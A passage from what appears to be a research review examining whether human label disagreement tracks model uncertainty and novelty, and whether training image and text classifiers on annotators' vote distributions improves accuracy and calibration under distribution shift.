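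The between-model part is less clear-cut, since it picked out ambiguous digits that the training data covered well. When the researchers repeated the test with models trained on clothing images, its AUROC for ambiguous images was only 0.57. The reconstruction score also varied greatly with the training data. It detected clothes shown to a digit classifier almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing (0.49) on digits shown to a clothing classifier.

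No crowd voted on these images. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 from each set and found a few failures, such as a "0 or 1" that most people would call a 0. They also criticize the ambiguous digits that Mukhoti and colleagues used, 37% of which have a single certain label. Both experiments show that ambiguity and novelty can occur separately, but they don't measure how human votes relate to either.

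### Faces with real votes

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, ran a similar test on the FER+ faces, which do have votes. They measured disagreement as the share of votes for anything other than the most popular expression. They trained five copies of DINOv2, a large pre-trained image network, on majority labels. The average entropy of the five models' predictions was the aleatoric score, and the between-model part of the uncertainty was the epistemic score. They also trained a network to predict the votes directly. To create unfamiliar inputs, they corrupted the faces with noise, blur and other changes.

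| Score | Rank correlation with human disagreement | AUROC for corrupted faces |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Between-model part | 0.586 | 0.599 |
| Network trained on the votes | 0.671 | 0.526 |

In their plot of the two scores, disputed faces cluster where average entropy is high, and unfamiliar images cluster where the between-model part is high. They correctly conclude that average entropy is more closely linked to disagreement and the between-model part to novelty, but the differences are small. The between-model part correlates with disagreement nearly as strongly as average entropy does. That correlation should be close to zero if the between-model part measured only novelty and disputed faces were no more unusual than others. The 95% intervals don't overlap, so the gap of 0.071 between the two correlations is probably real, but it is too small to show what caused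 a high score on a particular face. The two scores differ even less in how well they detect corruption.

As on ImageNet, the correlation of 0.586 may come mostly from the between-model part's overlap with average entropy, so it doesn't prove that disputed faces are unusual. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.85, accounting for average entropy would reduce the between-model part's correlation with disagreement to about 0.07.

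The result also depends heavily on how uncertainty is estimated. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used dropout in a single network on the same set of faces and found almost no correlation between human disagreement and the between-model part of the uncertainty.

Inoshita and Ueno used the separation to build a system that rejects a face when the between-model part is high, and otherwise reports the face as ambiguous if average entropy is high. With the threshold set to reject 70% of corrupted faces, it kept 18.0% of the uncorrupted faces that people disagreed about, compared with 9.8% for a system that used a single network's confidence. But it rejected the other 82.0%, so it was more likely to reject these faces than corrupted ones, which is the opposite of what it was meant to do.

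It did better on images that weren't faces. The between-model part averaged 0.232 on 176 such images and 0.104 on ordinary faces, with an AUROC of 0.754. Average entropy more than doubled, from 0.245 to 0.555, on 81 images whose expression the annotators had marked as unknown. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the scores separate better when the unfamiliar images are very different from the training data.

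### Using predicted votes to detect novelty

The network trained on the votes provides a more direct test. It was the best of the three at predicting which faces people would disagree about, but barely better than chance at detecting corrupted ones. This suggests that even a good prediction of human disagreement does not reliably identify novel inputs.

A second experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) built a classifier whose uncertainty score comes from disagreement in the labels. For an image with 34 votes for cat and 17 for dog, they require the probability of "cat" to be at least two-thirds and leave the remaining third unassigned. One output layer trains on the least favorable way to assign that third, and another trains on the most favorable. The uncertainty score is the difference between the two layers.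 When a vote is unanimous, nothing is left to assign, so both layers train on the same label.

A score built from human disagreement detected novelty when trained on CIFAR-10H and tested on four unfamiliar image sets: house numbers, places, clothes and ImageNet photographs. Its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.84.

The votes probably don't explain this result. Wang and Chau also trained the classifier on CIFAR-10 without any votes, softening every label by the same 5%, and it did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87. This version may have had more training images, so the comparison isn't perfect, but similar detection is clearly possible without information about which images people dispute. An ordinary deep ensemble did better still, at 0.94 to 0.98.

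Wang and Chau argue that novelty detection is the wrong test for their method. Novelty detection tests whether an image comes from the same source as the training data, which is a separate question from how much annotators leave undecided about its label. Annotators can disagree about an image from the usual source and all find one from elsewhere obvious.

### The cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. Its next choices were indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

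The usual summary of such tests is *shape bias*:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the answers that match the shape and the answers that match the texture. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, put the figure at about 0.96 for adults and typically 0.2 to 0.4 for neural networks.

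Their own experiment shows that the training labels allow either behavior. They trained ResNet-50 normally on 1.5 million labeled photographs. They also trained it on versions of these photographs that started out blurred, faded and low in contrast and gradually became clearer, to imitate how a child's vision develops. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 63.0% with normal training and 65.0% with the best version of the new method, but shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.70. Another version reached a shape bias of 0.90. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore give very different answers about the cat, even though people mostly agree on it. Retraining with different random seeds might not reveal this, because normal training tends to favor texture each time.

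Some newer models rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still relied mostly on texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models trained to generate images also tend to rely on shape, with large differences between objects.

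However, the gap between people and networks is probably smaller than the original test suggests. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in these images also includes color and fragments of shape. People in the original experiment answered by choosing an icon, which may have encouraged them to match outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the background texture was enough to raise networks' shape scores.

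Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that limiting a network's answers to a few classes also affects the result. When networks trained on ImageNet could choose any of its classes, an average of 4% of their answers matched the shape, 21% matched the texture, and about three-quarters matched neither. When they were limited to a few classes, 20% matched the shape and 30% matched the texture. Those averages imply a shape bias of 0.16 without the limit and 0.40 with it, for the same networks and images.

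They also made a new test with clearer images that show either shape or texture alone. On these, a standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference, and two families of large pre-trained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, favored shape.

People don't fully agree on the original images either. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is complete agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. So the cat with elephant skin is an example of human agreement mainly when people name the shape.

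Another test hides simple shapes in scenes, for example by arranging parts of a landscape to form a recognizable outline. Lu and colleagues say that people recognize these shapes effortlessly. A standard ResNet-50 identified 9% of them, GPT-4o 15% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%, although the researchers had told the last two to look for a hidden shape. Their own network reached 36%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current systems.

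The mismatch occurs with photographs as well as artificial images. In Ho-Phuoc's CIFAR-10 experiment, all six people correctly classified more than a third of the photographs that the best network got wrong.

### Noise that affects people and models

The best evidence for a link between disagreement and novelty comes from distorted pictures. Mendes and colleagues found a higher correlation on ImageNet-16H than on CIFAR-10H, probably because ImageNet-16H has added noise. When Inoshita and Ueno corrupted the FER+ faces, a single network's accuracy fell from 85% to 61% at the highest level of corruption, and both uncertainty scores rose. They didn't collect new votes on the corrupted faces, but people would presumably have disagreed more about them too.

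Noise can produce a correlation even if people and models find different pictures difficult. Suppose half of a set of images are clean and half are noisy. Human disagreement and model uncertainty both average 0.1 on the clean images and 0.5 on the noisy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each half. Even if the two measures are completely unrelated within each half, their correlation across the whole set is

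$$r = \frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.64$$

because each half's average is 0.2 away from the overall average. To find out whether people and models struggle with the same pictures, researchers would need to compare images with the same amount of noise.

The link is still useful when the expected change is a dirty lens or bad weather. But the disagreement then shows that the picture is missing information, not that it is unlike the training data. If a network were trained on many noisy photographs, new ones would resemble its training data, and people would still disagree about them. A network can also fail well before people do, as seemed to happen when Ho-Phuoc added light noise to the CIFAR-10 images.

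Votes on the training set measure disagreement only about the images in it. To use disagreement as a warning about new kinds of input, developers would have to collect votes on those inputs, or predict the votes with a model that may be unreliable on them.

### Votes on inputs that fit no class

Most annotation tasks make people choose from a fixed list, so the votes on an unfamiliar input depend heavily on the options. Suppose people must assign one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to a fox and a teapot, neither of which belongs to any of them. Nearly everyone might choose "dog" for the fox, giving an entropy close to zero. Votes for the teapot might scatter across all ten classes, giving an entropy close to the maximum, so only the teapot would look disputed.

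Forcing people to choose a label can also make an unfamiliar object look like an ordinary borderline case. Suppose 96 of 100 people would answer "none of these" if they could, three would choose "dog" and one would choose "cat". Without that option, if the 96 split between "dog" and "cat" in the same proportion as the other four, the vote becomes 75 to 25.

Even strange images can produce some agreement. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) showed people images designed to fool networks and asked them to choose the best of 48 labels. The network's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. People's guesses weren't random, but agreement on a label under these conditions doesn't mean the image shows that object.

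Classifiers face the same restriction. The softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores $s_k$ into probabilities, gives the same result if every score changes by the same amount $c$:

$$\frac{e^{s_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With two classes, raw scores of 12 and 10 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 2 and 0. The lower scores may reflect much weaker evidence for both classes, but the probabilities are the same. Human votes and predictive entropy could therefore agree closely on an unfamiliar input simply because both are limited to the given classes, with no option for "none of these".

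The right label distribution for inputs unlike the training data is also unclear. D'Angelo and Henning note that the true probability of each label is defined only for inputs that the data source can produce. A teapot in a dataset of animals and vehicles, for example, has no correct split between "cat" and "truck" for annotators' votes to estimate.

Letting people reject labels helps pick out inputs unlike the training data. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators judged whether a label applied to an image, and nobody selected the official label for 150 of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on generated images with effects such as snow, had annotators choose between "class", "partly class" and "not class", which separates doubtful examples from images that don't belong to the class at all.

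Annotators for FER+ could mark a picture as not being a face, and the 176 non-face images that Inoshita and Ueno tested are those that a majority marked this way. The extra option let annotators identify these unfamiliar inputs by agreeing that they were not faces, rather than by disagreeing about the expression.

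## Do models trained on human label distributions generalize better under shift?

Training on annotators' votes probably makes image classifiers slightly more accurate when the test data change, but few researchers have tested this. The main experiment found gains of one to two percentage points, and a test on text had mixed results. Training on votes has a clearer effect on overconfidence, which it reduces, although simpler methods may do much the same.

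### Why votes might help

Developers want a model to have a low loss on labels it hasn't seen yet. Suppose that a share $p_k$ of future labels for a certain kind of image will be class $k$, and that the network gives that class a probability of $q_k$. The expected cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so a network minimizes its expected loss by outputting the true probabilities. Peterson and colleagues argue that, for photographs, people's votes are the best available estimate of those probabilities and therefore the right training target.

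That argument applies only to images from the same source as the training data. A network could output the right probabilities for every CIFAR-10 photograph and still misclassify zebras, so the prediction that training on human votes helps more with unfamiliar images needs separate support.

One possible reason is that votes contain more information than hard labels about how classes relate. The hard label "deer" gives nine comparisons, because it implies that an image is closer to deer than to each of the other nine classes. A soft label with ten different probabilities ranks all 45 pairs of classes. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) uses counts like these to argue that soft labels help most when there are few examples or many classes. The advantage is smaller for CIFAR-10H, because annotators were unanimous on more than a third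 of the images, and a unanimous vote doesn't rank the other nine classes.

Training on human votes may also reduce underspecification. Many different networks can give "deer" nearly 100% on a deer photograph, but fewer will also divide the remaining probability among the other labels as human votes do. If those networks rely more on the animal and less on the background, they should do better on new kinds of picture, but this has to be tested.

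### Eight networks on increasingly unfamiliar images

Peterson and colleagues trained eight image networks, including VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 images. They trained one version of each network on the human votes and another on the official hard labels. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training on 9,000 images and holding out a different 1,000 each time, and averaged the results.

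They then tested the networks on four kinds of image, from most to least familiar:

- **CIFAR-10:** the 50,000 images of the standard training set, which these networks had not seen.
- **CIFAR-10.1:** newer images chosen to match the kinds of object in CIFAR-10, in two overlapping sets of 2,000.
- **CINIC-10:** 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs from equivalent classes.
- **ImageNet-Far:** about 64,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs of more distantly related things, including the zebras that count as "horse".

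Training on votes gave higher accuracy and lower cross-entropy for every network on every test set. The table shows the averages for the nearest and farthest sets.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-Far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hard labels | 83.5% | 49.4% |
| Accuracy, votes | 84.5% | 51.4% |
| Cross-entropy, hard labels | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Cross-entropy, votes | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Training networks on people's votes lowered cross-entropy by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far. On held-out CIFAR-10H images, these networks were also about 5% better at predicting people's second choice.

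The effect was in the same direction for all eight networks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But 9,000 images is a small training set, and accuracy of about 84% is low for CIFAR-10. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the networks on 50,000 images with official labels, then continued training on the votes. For this experiment, they report only that the votes did not reduce accuracy. The accuracy gain may therefore depend on having few training images.

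### Does the benefit grow with shift?

Peterson and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows as the test images become less familiar. Measured in percentage points it does, from 1 to 2. But the networks trained on hard labels made about three times as many errors on ImageNet-Far, so there were many more errors to correct. The share of errors removed was

$$\frac{16.5 - 15.5}{16.5} \approx 6\% \text{ on CIFAR-10}, \qquad \frac{50.6 - 48.6}{50.6} \approx 4\% \text{ on ImageNet-Far}$$

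By this measure the benefit shrinks. A third measure, the odds of a correct answer, rises by about 8% on both sets. Percentage points are the natural measure of how many more images a system will get right. They are weaker evidence that votes teach something especially useful for unfamiliar images, because a method that fixed the same fraction of errors on every set would also gain more points on harder sets.

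The relative fall in cross-entropy is also uncertain. The figures of 29% and 38% match those calculated from the table's rounded values, but because of rounding, the fall could be anywhere from 15% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and from 35% to 41% on ImageNet-Far. The absolute fall clearly grows, from about 0.2 to about 1.1, but lower confidence alone could produce that.

### How much is just lower confidence?

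A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a cross-entropy of $\ln 10$, or 2.30. On ImageNet-Far, the networks trained on hard labels were right about half the time but had a worse cross-entropy of 2.9, so they must have made many mistakes with very high confidence.

A simple calculation shows how much lower confidence could help. Suppose a network with accuracy $a$ has the same confidence $c$ in every answer and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. Its cross-entropy is

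$$L(c) = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln\frac{1-c}{9}$$

A hypothetical network with the hard-label accuracy of 49.4% and a constant confidence of 97% has a loss of 2.90. Lowering its confidence to 49.4% reduces the loss to 1.80, the same as the networks trained on votes. Its answers don't change, and it has no information about which images are hard or which classes look alike. The whole improvement in cross-entropy on ImageNet-Far could therefore have come from lower confidence.

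On CIFAR-10, using one confidence level for every image would give a loss of 0.81, which is worse than either kind of training. A developer also couldn't choose a confidence of 49.4% without knowing the accuracy on the new images, whereas the networks trained on votes became less confident without seeing those images. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the details of the votes mattered.

Peterson and colleagues also found that, on held-out images, training on votes made networks far less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right. Temperature scaling can produce a similar pattern if wrong answers start out with lower confidence. With two classes, for example, a temperature of 2 lowers 99.97% confidence to 98.2%, but 88% to 73%.

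Temperature scaling, which can lower a model's confidence after training, can't explain the gains in accuracy because it never changes which class ranks first. But soft labels of any kind might improve accuracy by discouraging a network from memorizing its training images. Testing whether the information in the human votes also helps requires comparing them with other soft labels.

### Comparisons with other soft labels

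Peterson and colleagues made such a comparison in their second experiment, the one that started with networks trained on 50,000 images. They continued training on 9,000 images with five kinds of label:

- The official hard labels.
- *Mixup*, which blends two images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label 70% cat and 30% truck.
- Class-average votes, which give every cat image the average votes for cats. These labels show which classes people confuse, but not which images they dispute.
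- The votes for each image.
- A single label drawn at random from an image's votes each time the network sees it.

The table shows average cross-entropy for five of the eight networks, calculated from the individual results. The CIFAR-10.1 column uses the set with equal numbers of images per class.

| Labels used in the last stage | Held-out images, scored on votes | Held-out images, scored on official labels | CIFAR-10.1 |
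|---|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Mixup | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Class-average votes | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Votes for each image | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Randomly drawn votes | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

For predicting people's votes, it clearly helped to train on the votes for each image. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) gives a sense of how much information class averages lose. On CIFAR-10H, a perfect predictor that knew only an image's majority class and the average votes for that class would have a loss 0.095 higher than one that knew the image's own votes. The gap in the table is similar, at 0.08. (The "shift" in that paper's title is a change of training loss, and all the images come from CIFAR-10H.)

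On CIFAR-10.1, however, class-average votes worked as well as each image's own votes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from softer labels and information about which classes look alike, rather than information about which images people dispute. Randomly drawn votes did better still and were best or tied for best with all five networks. They contain the same information about each image as the full votes, so their advantage may come from the randomness, which can discourage memorization.

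Peterson and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from imitating human uncertainty and not just from using soft labels. Their results support this for predicting human votes, but only weakly for CIFAR-10.1, where one network scored 0.43 with mixup and 0.48 when trained on each image's own votes.

The results on official labels fit the prediction about shift. Training on votes slightly raised the loss on ordinary held-out images, from 0.15 to 0.17, but lowered it on CIFAR-10.1. Lower confidence could also cause this reversal. When the network is right, giving the correct class a probability of 95% instead of 99.9% adds only 0.05 to the loss on that image. When it is wrong, giving the correct class 1% instead of 0.1% reduces the loss by 2.3. Lower confidence therefore helps more as mistakes become more common.

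The researchers also averaged the predictions of all eight networks as they were before the last stage of training. This ensemble had a cross-entropy of 0.41 on people's votes, better than any single network at that stage but worse than the networks trained on votes. They didn't test label smoothing or temperature scaling, and they didn't run any of these comparisons on CINIC-10 or ImageNet-Far, where the shift is larger.

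### Deliberate attacks

Peterson and colleagues also tested the networks on images with small changes designed to fool them. Under a simple one-step attack, networks trained on votes had about half the cross-entropy of those trained on hard labels, and five of the eight were more accurate, with the largest gain from 17% to 29%. A stronger, many-step attack reduced accuracy to about 1% with votes and 0% with hard labels, although the loss rose more slowly with votes.

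### The same test sets with more kinds of label

Sucholutsky and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment. They trained five networks on the CIFAR-10H images and used the same test sets. Their team overlaps with the original one, so this isn't an independent replication, and no outside group appears to have published one on ImageNet-Far.

Besides the original votes, Sucholutsky and colleagues used a new set of more than 500,000 ratings, in which people moved a slider for each of the ten classes to show how well it matched the image. They also used CIFAR-10S, collected by Collins and colleagues, in which annotators gave probabilities for the two most likely classes and could rule out others. CIFAR-10S covers only 1,000 images, so Sucholutsky and colleagues gave the other 9,000 either hard labels or soft labels simulated from the slider ratings.

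They report that soft labels again outperformed hard labels, by a margin that grew as the shift increased. They also included label smoothing at two strengths, about 5% and 20%. In discussing the shifted sets, however, they compare soft labels only with hard ones and don't say whether people's labels beat smoothing. They give numbers for smoothing in a separate experiment on small training sets.

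| Cross-entropy after training on | 80 images per class | 8 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Light label smoothing | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| Heavy label smoothing | 1.71 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10H votes | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Slider ratings | 1.70 | 2.12 |

With 80 images per class, heavy label smoothing achieved about 70% of the improvement that came from training on human votes, and it required no extra labeling. With eight images per class, smoothing did slightly better than votes, although every method's loss was close to 2.30, the loss of a uniform guess.

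In a further experiment, Sucholutsky and colleagues varied how soft the simulated labels were by spreading them over two, three, four or all ten classes. They measured cross-entropy on each test set.

| Classes per label | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CINIC-10 | ImageNet-Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

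Spreading labels over four classes instead of two slightly raised the loss on CIFAR-10 but clearly lowered it on ImageNet-Far, so somewhat softer labels help more when the images are less familiar. That could be because third and fourth choices contain useful information about similarity, or because softer labels make networks less confident. Labels spread over all ten classes did much worse on familiar images and about as well as two-class labels on ImageNet-Far, so the softest labels weren't the best at any degree of shift.

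The same team collected about 35 typicality ratings for each image. They made training labels by giving the official class a probability equal to its typicality and dividing the rest evenly among the other classes. With 80 images per class, these labels did much worse than hard labels (2.10 compared with 1.80). The team didn't report whether disputed CIFAR-10H images are atypical, though the ratings could be used to check.

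### Text from a different source

In *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Wright and Augenstein (2022) tested soft labels on four text tasks whose training and test data came from different sources. They trained the language model RoBERTa with 20 random seeds per method.

| Task | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 800 sentence pairs, 10 labels each | SNLI image captions |
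| Does a sentence state a cause? | 975 sentences from medical abstracts, at least 15 labels each | 1,126 sentences from health news and research papers |
| What part of speech is each word? | 1,000 tweets, at least 5 labels per word | 3,914 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Is a comment toxic? | Online comments labeled by raters from selected identity groups | Similar comments with labels from a different group of raters |

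The toxicity task tests a change of annotators more than a change of text. For each task, Wright and Augenstein compared soft labels with the majority vote and with reference labels, which came from experts or, for toxicity, from the original raters. They scored the models by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

On the first two tasks, models trained only on soft labels beat those trained on the reference labels, and adding the reference labels to the soft ones made the results worse. The scores varied widely between seeds, probably because the training sets were small. The soft and reference labels also came from different people, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of softness.

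Soft labels did not improve part-of-speech tagging under shift, and training on the expert labels alone worked best. Wright and Augenstein suggest that the expert labels had an unusual advantage in these data. The experts had corrected the output of a program trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, the source of the test sentences, while the crowd had labeled from scratch and saw only three words at a time.

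For toxicity, training on the new raters' majority vote lowered F1 by almost 20 points compared with training on the original raters' labels. Soft labels did much better than the majority vote, but those based on plain vote shares produced significantly worse classifiers than those from two statistical methods that estimate each annotator's reliability. These methods treat disagreement partly as error, so their soft labels reflect uncertainty about which answer is right more than a split in opinion.

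Another method turned vote counts into probabilities with the softmax function. This turns a 6–4 vote into 88% to 12%, and a 10–5 vote into 99% to 1%, which is almost a hard label. The method worked well on the first two tasks and badly on toxicity, so the soft labels that generalized well didn't always resemble the label distribution. No single method was best on every task, and combining the soft labels from several methods gave the most consistent results.

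Wright and Augenstein also measured *calibrated log-likelihood*, which scores a model's probabilities after temperature scaling. Soft labels improved it on every task except part-of-speech tagging, and the improvement was largest on the two tasks with little training data. This is the best evidence that soft labels can do more under shift than lower a model's overall confidence, because temperature scaling largely removes the benefit of lower confidence before the comparison.

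### Later studies on familiar data

Three later studies compared soft and hard labels on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They measured accuracy and how well a model's outputs fit the annotators' votes, but none measured accuracy under shift.

Singh and colleagues at Microsoft used their balanced CIFAR-10H sample, the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, and POPQUORN, a set of texts rated for politeness by about seven people each. Pavlovic and colleagues studied MNIST digits and the generated ambiguous digits that Mukhoti and colleagues introduced. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the other 2,000.

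The table compares training on majority labels with training on votes. The digit results cover only disputed images and the best of three networks. Fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the votes, so lower is better.

| Study | Data | Accuracy: majority → votes | Fit: majority → votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | ChaosNLI | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.37 → 0.32 |
| Singh and colleagues | POPQUORN | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.43 → 0.36 |
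| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10H, balanced sample | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.60 → 0.41 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | MNIST | 73.7% → 76.6% | 1.66 → 0.67 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Generated digits | 60.7% → 65.1% | 0.91 → 0.48 |
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh | CIFAR-10H | 85.7% → 86.9% | 0.57 → 0.36 |

Votes improved the fit in every case but improved accuracy only in some. Singh and colleagues report an average improvement in fit of 32%, but the improvements in the table are 13%, 16% and 32% (the last for their CIFAR-10H sample), which average about 20%.

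Pavlovic and colleagues note that the 2019 experiment may have a problem. Collecting votes can correct wrong official labels, so gains attributed to soft labels might come from those corrections. Their own experiment measures the two effects separately. On disputed MNIST digits, switching from the original labels to the new majority labels changed the three networks' accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 percentage points, and switching from majority labels to soft labels added 0.9 to 4.9 points. Most of the gain on those digits therefore came from using soft labels. On generated digits where annotators were unanimous, the new majority labels alone added 9 to 15 points, because many of the original labels didn't match what people saw.

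Peterson and colleagues compared votes with official labels, so their gains could partly come from corrected label errors. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation, since the official CIFAR-10 labels are fairly accurate and the majority vote is sometimes wrong, as with the deer photograph. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh instead compared votes with majority labels, which have the same top answers, and found a gain of 1.2 points, close to the 1 point that Peterson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

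### Sampled votes work as well as soft labels

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh mainly wanted to know whether training needs soft labels at all. They drew one vote per image at the start of each pass through the data and trained on it as a hard label. For an image with 34 votes for cat and 17 for dog, the label would be "dog" in about a third of the passes. They proved that the average loss is then the same as with the soft label:

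$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\ln q_y\right] = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

The results were almost identical too. The table also includes two methods that use only the majority label. The last column is the rank correlation between the network's predictive entropy and human disagreement.

| Training method | Cross-entropy on votes | Accuracy | Correlation with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.73 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
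| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.55 | 88.2% | 0.25 |
| Soft labels | 0.51 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| Sampled votes | 0.51 | 87.0% | 0.39 |

Label smoothing and mixup both lowered the cross-entropy, but they made the network worse at being uncertain about the images people disagree about. Training on human votes improved both measures, so the network learned from the votes which images people dispute, at least for images like those in the training set. Mixup gave higher accuracy than training on votes, and it needs no extra annotators.

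In another control, the researchers gave each image the votes from another image chosen at random, and accuracy fell to 12%. They take this as evidence that each image must keep its own votes. But the shuffled labels usually had the wrong top class, so almost any network would have failed. Shuffling votes only among images of the same class would be a fairer test.

They also tested how well the networks detected unfamiliar images, using house numbers and CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. On CIFAR-100, the chance that an unfamiliar image had higher predictive entropy than a familiar one was 0.813 with sampled votes and 0.808 with soft labels, a difference that could easily be chance. Both methods use votes, so the comparison doesn't show whether votes work better than hard labels. The test also measures how well the networks detect unfamiliar images, not how accurately they classify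 them.

The word "generalization" can be misleading in this literature. In their work on CIFAR-10S, Collins and colleagues use it for cross-entropy on held-out human soft labels, which measures how well a network predicts people's answers to similar images. Singh and colleagues found that soft labels make a network's uncertainty follow human disagreement more closely, which is also a result about how well the network fits people's labels.

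### How many votes does training need?

Peterson and colleagues paid each CIFAR-10H annotator $1.50, or nearly $3,900 in total. Labeling a dataset of millions of images this way would be expensive. But they note that about 30% of the images account for most of the human uncertainty, so developers could collect extra votes only for those, if they could find them in advance.

Fewer votes per image may also be enough. Pavlovic and colleagues got their gains on digits with about six annotations per image. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated smaller crowds by drawing five votes per image from CIFAR-10H. Cross-entropy on the full votes was 0.59 after training on soft labels made from those five, 0.56 after training on sampled votes, and 0.73 after training on majority labels from the full vote. Sampled votes did better than soft labels at every crowd size they tried, but with only five runs per size,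 none of the differences remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. These results are for familiar images, so they don't show how many votes a network would need to gain accuracy under shift.
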